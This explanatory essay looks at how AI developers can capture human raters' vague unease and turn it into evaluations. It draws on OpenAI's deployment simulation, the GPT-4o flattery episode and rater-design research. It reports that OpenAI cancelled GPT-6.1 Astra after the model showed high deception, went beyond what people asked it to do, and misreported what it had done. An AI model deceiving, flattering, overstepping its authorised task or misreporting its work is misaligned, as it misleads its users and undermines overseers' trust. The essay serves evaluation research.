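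In 2026 OpenAI added ways to find faults that its written tests missed. *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) describes one. The company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply, has the new model write a replacement and checks the results for new kinds of failure. The prompts are typical of what people ask, whereas testers and evaluation writers tend to choose difficult ones. This method might well have revealed the change in GPT-4o if somebody had thought to check for flattery. It can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so on a service that handled a billion messages a day, a fault just below that limit could occur nearly 5,000 times daily.

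Employees' everyday use of a model can also expose such faults. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model built for long tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that existing evaluations hadn't covered, and OpenAI paused access. This supports the idea that people who use a system will find problems that no criterion describes. But people could observe and describe the model's unwanted actions, so they didn't need to rely on a feeling.

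By September 2026, OpenAI required its GPT-6 Astra model to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use it. Later that month, the company cancelled the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within the authorised task and the other on reporting truthfully what it had done.

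Testers' impressions may have played some part in the cancellation. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's researchers raised concerns during internal testing, but does not say whether any of those concerns began as a hunch. The reasons Jain gave are test results about specific behaviour.

The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI now treats deception as grounds for blocking a release, whereas in early 2025 it used its deception tests mainly to track progress. The cancellation is not evidence that OpenAI would stop a launch because testers felt uneasy, since the scores were also bad. To see whether OpenAI keeps that promise, we would need another case like April 2025, when the scores looked good but the testers were worried. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes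 fixed evaluations for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.

### Recording a doubt without letting it decide

OpenAI weighed the testers' unease in deciding whether to launch. A developer can instead record such doubts and use them only to decide what to examine next.

The simplest way to record a rater's unease is a button, separate from the label, that the rater can press without giving a reason. The direct evidence for this design comes from medicine, where one rule for excluding serious infection in children includes the doctor's gut feeling as a separate item. Pressing the button takes a second, so nearly all the work is in reviewing the flagged items.

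In the earlier invented example, raters flagged 418 of 10,000 outputs, and 20 of those had a hidden problem. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each flag, the review takes about 70 hours, or three and a half hours for each problem found. Reading outputs at random would take about 33 hours per problem. Whether a problem is worth three and a half hours of review depends on the harm it could do. Advice that could cause an overdose would be worth it, but a slightly pompous tone probably would not.

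The button has to be optional, because requiring raters to use it would produce forced answers. Pressing it shouldn't affect a rater's accuracy score or pay, or raters will learn to stop flagging.

Free comments give a reviewer more information, but many raters won't write them, as Google's study of AI-generated images found. Writing also takes time, and requiring reasons may lead people to invent some. A form can reduce that pressure by placing the comment box after the rating and accepting "I don't know why" as an answer. Raters who can't explain a reaction may still be able to point to the passage that caused it, so the form could then include an easier question, such as which sentence first seemed wrong or what might happen to the user.

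Another option is to let raters skip items. Nihar Shah and Dengyong Zhou, in *Double or Nothing* (2015), designed a payment scheme that encourages raters to answer only when their confidence exceeds a threshold $T$. The project hides some test questions with known answers among the ordinary ones. A rater's pay starts at a small sum and is multiplied by $1/T$ for each correct answer to a test question, so it doubles each time if $T$ is one half. Skipping a test question leaves the pay unchanged, and a wrong answer to any of them reduces it to zero. A rater with probability $p$ of being right therefore multiplies the expected pay by $p/T$ by answering, which is better than skipping only if $p$ is greater than $T$. In preliminary experiments with more than 900 pairs of workers and tasks, error rates fell significantly at the same cost or less.

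Letting raters skip items and scoring their other answers against known ones works well for questions such as whether a photograph contains a bridge. It is riskier for moral ratings, because the "known" answers come from the guidelines. A rater who thinks a guideline is wrong would learn to skip the items it covers, and the developer would miss the disagreement it most needs to see. The developer can avoid some of that loss by reviewing items that several raters skipped. Allowing skipping is also humane, since some of the material is distressing.

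### Criteria first, intuition last

In 1955, Daniel Kahneman, a lieutenant with a psychology degree, tried a different way of interviewing Israeli army recruits to judge how well they would do in combat units. Interviewers had been chatting with each recruit for 15 to 20 minutes and forming a general impression, but these impressions were almost useless for predicting how recruits did later.

As Kahneman recounts in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), he replaced the chat with factual questions about six traits, including responsibility and sociability. Interviewers asked questions such as how many jobs a recruit had held and how often he saw his friends. They scored each trait from 1 to 5 before moving on to the next, so that a good first impression would be less likely to raise every score. The interviewers hated it, and one complained that he was turning them into robots. Kahneman compromised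 by having them close their eyes after scoring all six traits, imagine the recruit as a soldier and give him an overall score from 1 to 5.

After several hundred interviews, Kahneman compared the scores with commanding officers' evaluations. The sum of the six trait scores predicted the evaluations much better than the old impressions had, though far from perfectly. To his surprise, the score that interviewers gave with their eyes closed predicted them just as well. He gave the sum and this score equal weight in the final formula.

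That result doesn't by itself show that intuition added anything, because the final score might simply have repeated the other six. Suppose that the sum and the intuitive score each have a correlation of $r$ with later performance, and a correlation of $\rho$ with each other. If they have the same spread, the correlation of their average with performance is:

$$r\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}$$

When $r$ is 0.30, the average of the two scores reaches 0.36 if $\rho$ is 0.4, but only 0.32 if $\rho$ is 0.8. If the two scores always match, averaging them gains nothing. A developer could calculate this from its own ratings if it had a record of outcomes. Kahneman's outcome was also a set of human judgments, and the commanders may have liked the same sort of recruit as the interviewers did.

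Later research on hiring strongly supports the first half of the method. In a 2022 review of many studies, Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated that scores from structured interviews correlated at 0.42 with job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones. The research is less encouraging about relying on intuition for the final judgment. Nathan Kuncel and colleagues (2013) found that the correlation with job performance was 0.44 when a formula combined the information about job applicants, and 0.28 when experts combined the same information in their heads.

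The safest reading is that the final intuition should count as one more score with a fixed weight, as in Kahneman's formula, and should not overrule the other scores. This extra score adds a few seconds per item if a project already uses a rubric. In a project that uses quick comparisons, most of the added time would go to scoring the criteria, since the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* were much slower when they scored by rubric.

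Asking for the overall score last may cause raters to miss problems that the guidelines don't name. After several minutes on completeness and accuracy, they may no longer notice that an answer is creepy. A project could test this with little extra work by having a random half of its raters give the overall score first, then checking which half's scores better predict later complaints.

### Turning flags into criteria

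A flag becomes more useful once somebody finds out what caused it. OpenAI did something similar with its long-running model, using the failures its staff had observed to build new evaluations. It found that models that improved on these evaluations behaved more safely in real use. The evaluations came from known incidents rather than from unease, so reviewers of flagged items would also have to establish first that anything was wrong.

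Researchers could begin by grouping the items raters flagged and looking for what they share. Annotator Policy Models, which infer a rater's rules from the rater's labels, might help where raters can't explain why they flagged something. Researchers could then write down the pattern they suspect as a hypothesis and test it on new conversations. Anthropic's Petri, a free tool released in October 2025, makes this fairly quick. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, one AI model plays out conversations with the model under test, and another scores the transcripts. Anthropic tried it on 14 models with 111 such descriptions. Because an AI assigns the scores, people still need to read some of the transcripts.

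Some hypotheses will turn out to reflect prejudice. If raters flag answers written in a dialect, a reviewer can have them rewritten in standard English and see whether the flags disappear. If they do, and the rewriting changed nothing else that matters, the reviewer should not write a criterion based on those flags.

If OpenAI had followed these steps in April 2025, it could have asked the uneasy testers to mark the conversations that bothered them, then sent the same prompts to the previous version of GPT-4o. Comparing the replies might have shown that the new model agreed with people more, a problem OpenAI's staff already called sycophancy. The comparison would have taken perhaps a few days. The testers would only have needed to persuade the company to investigate, without having to prove that they were right.
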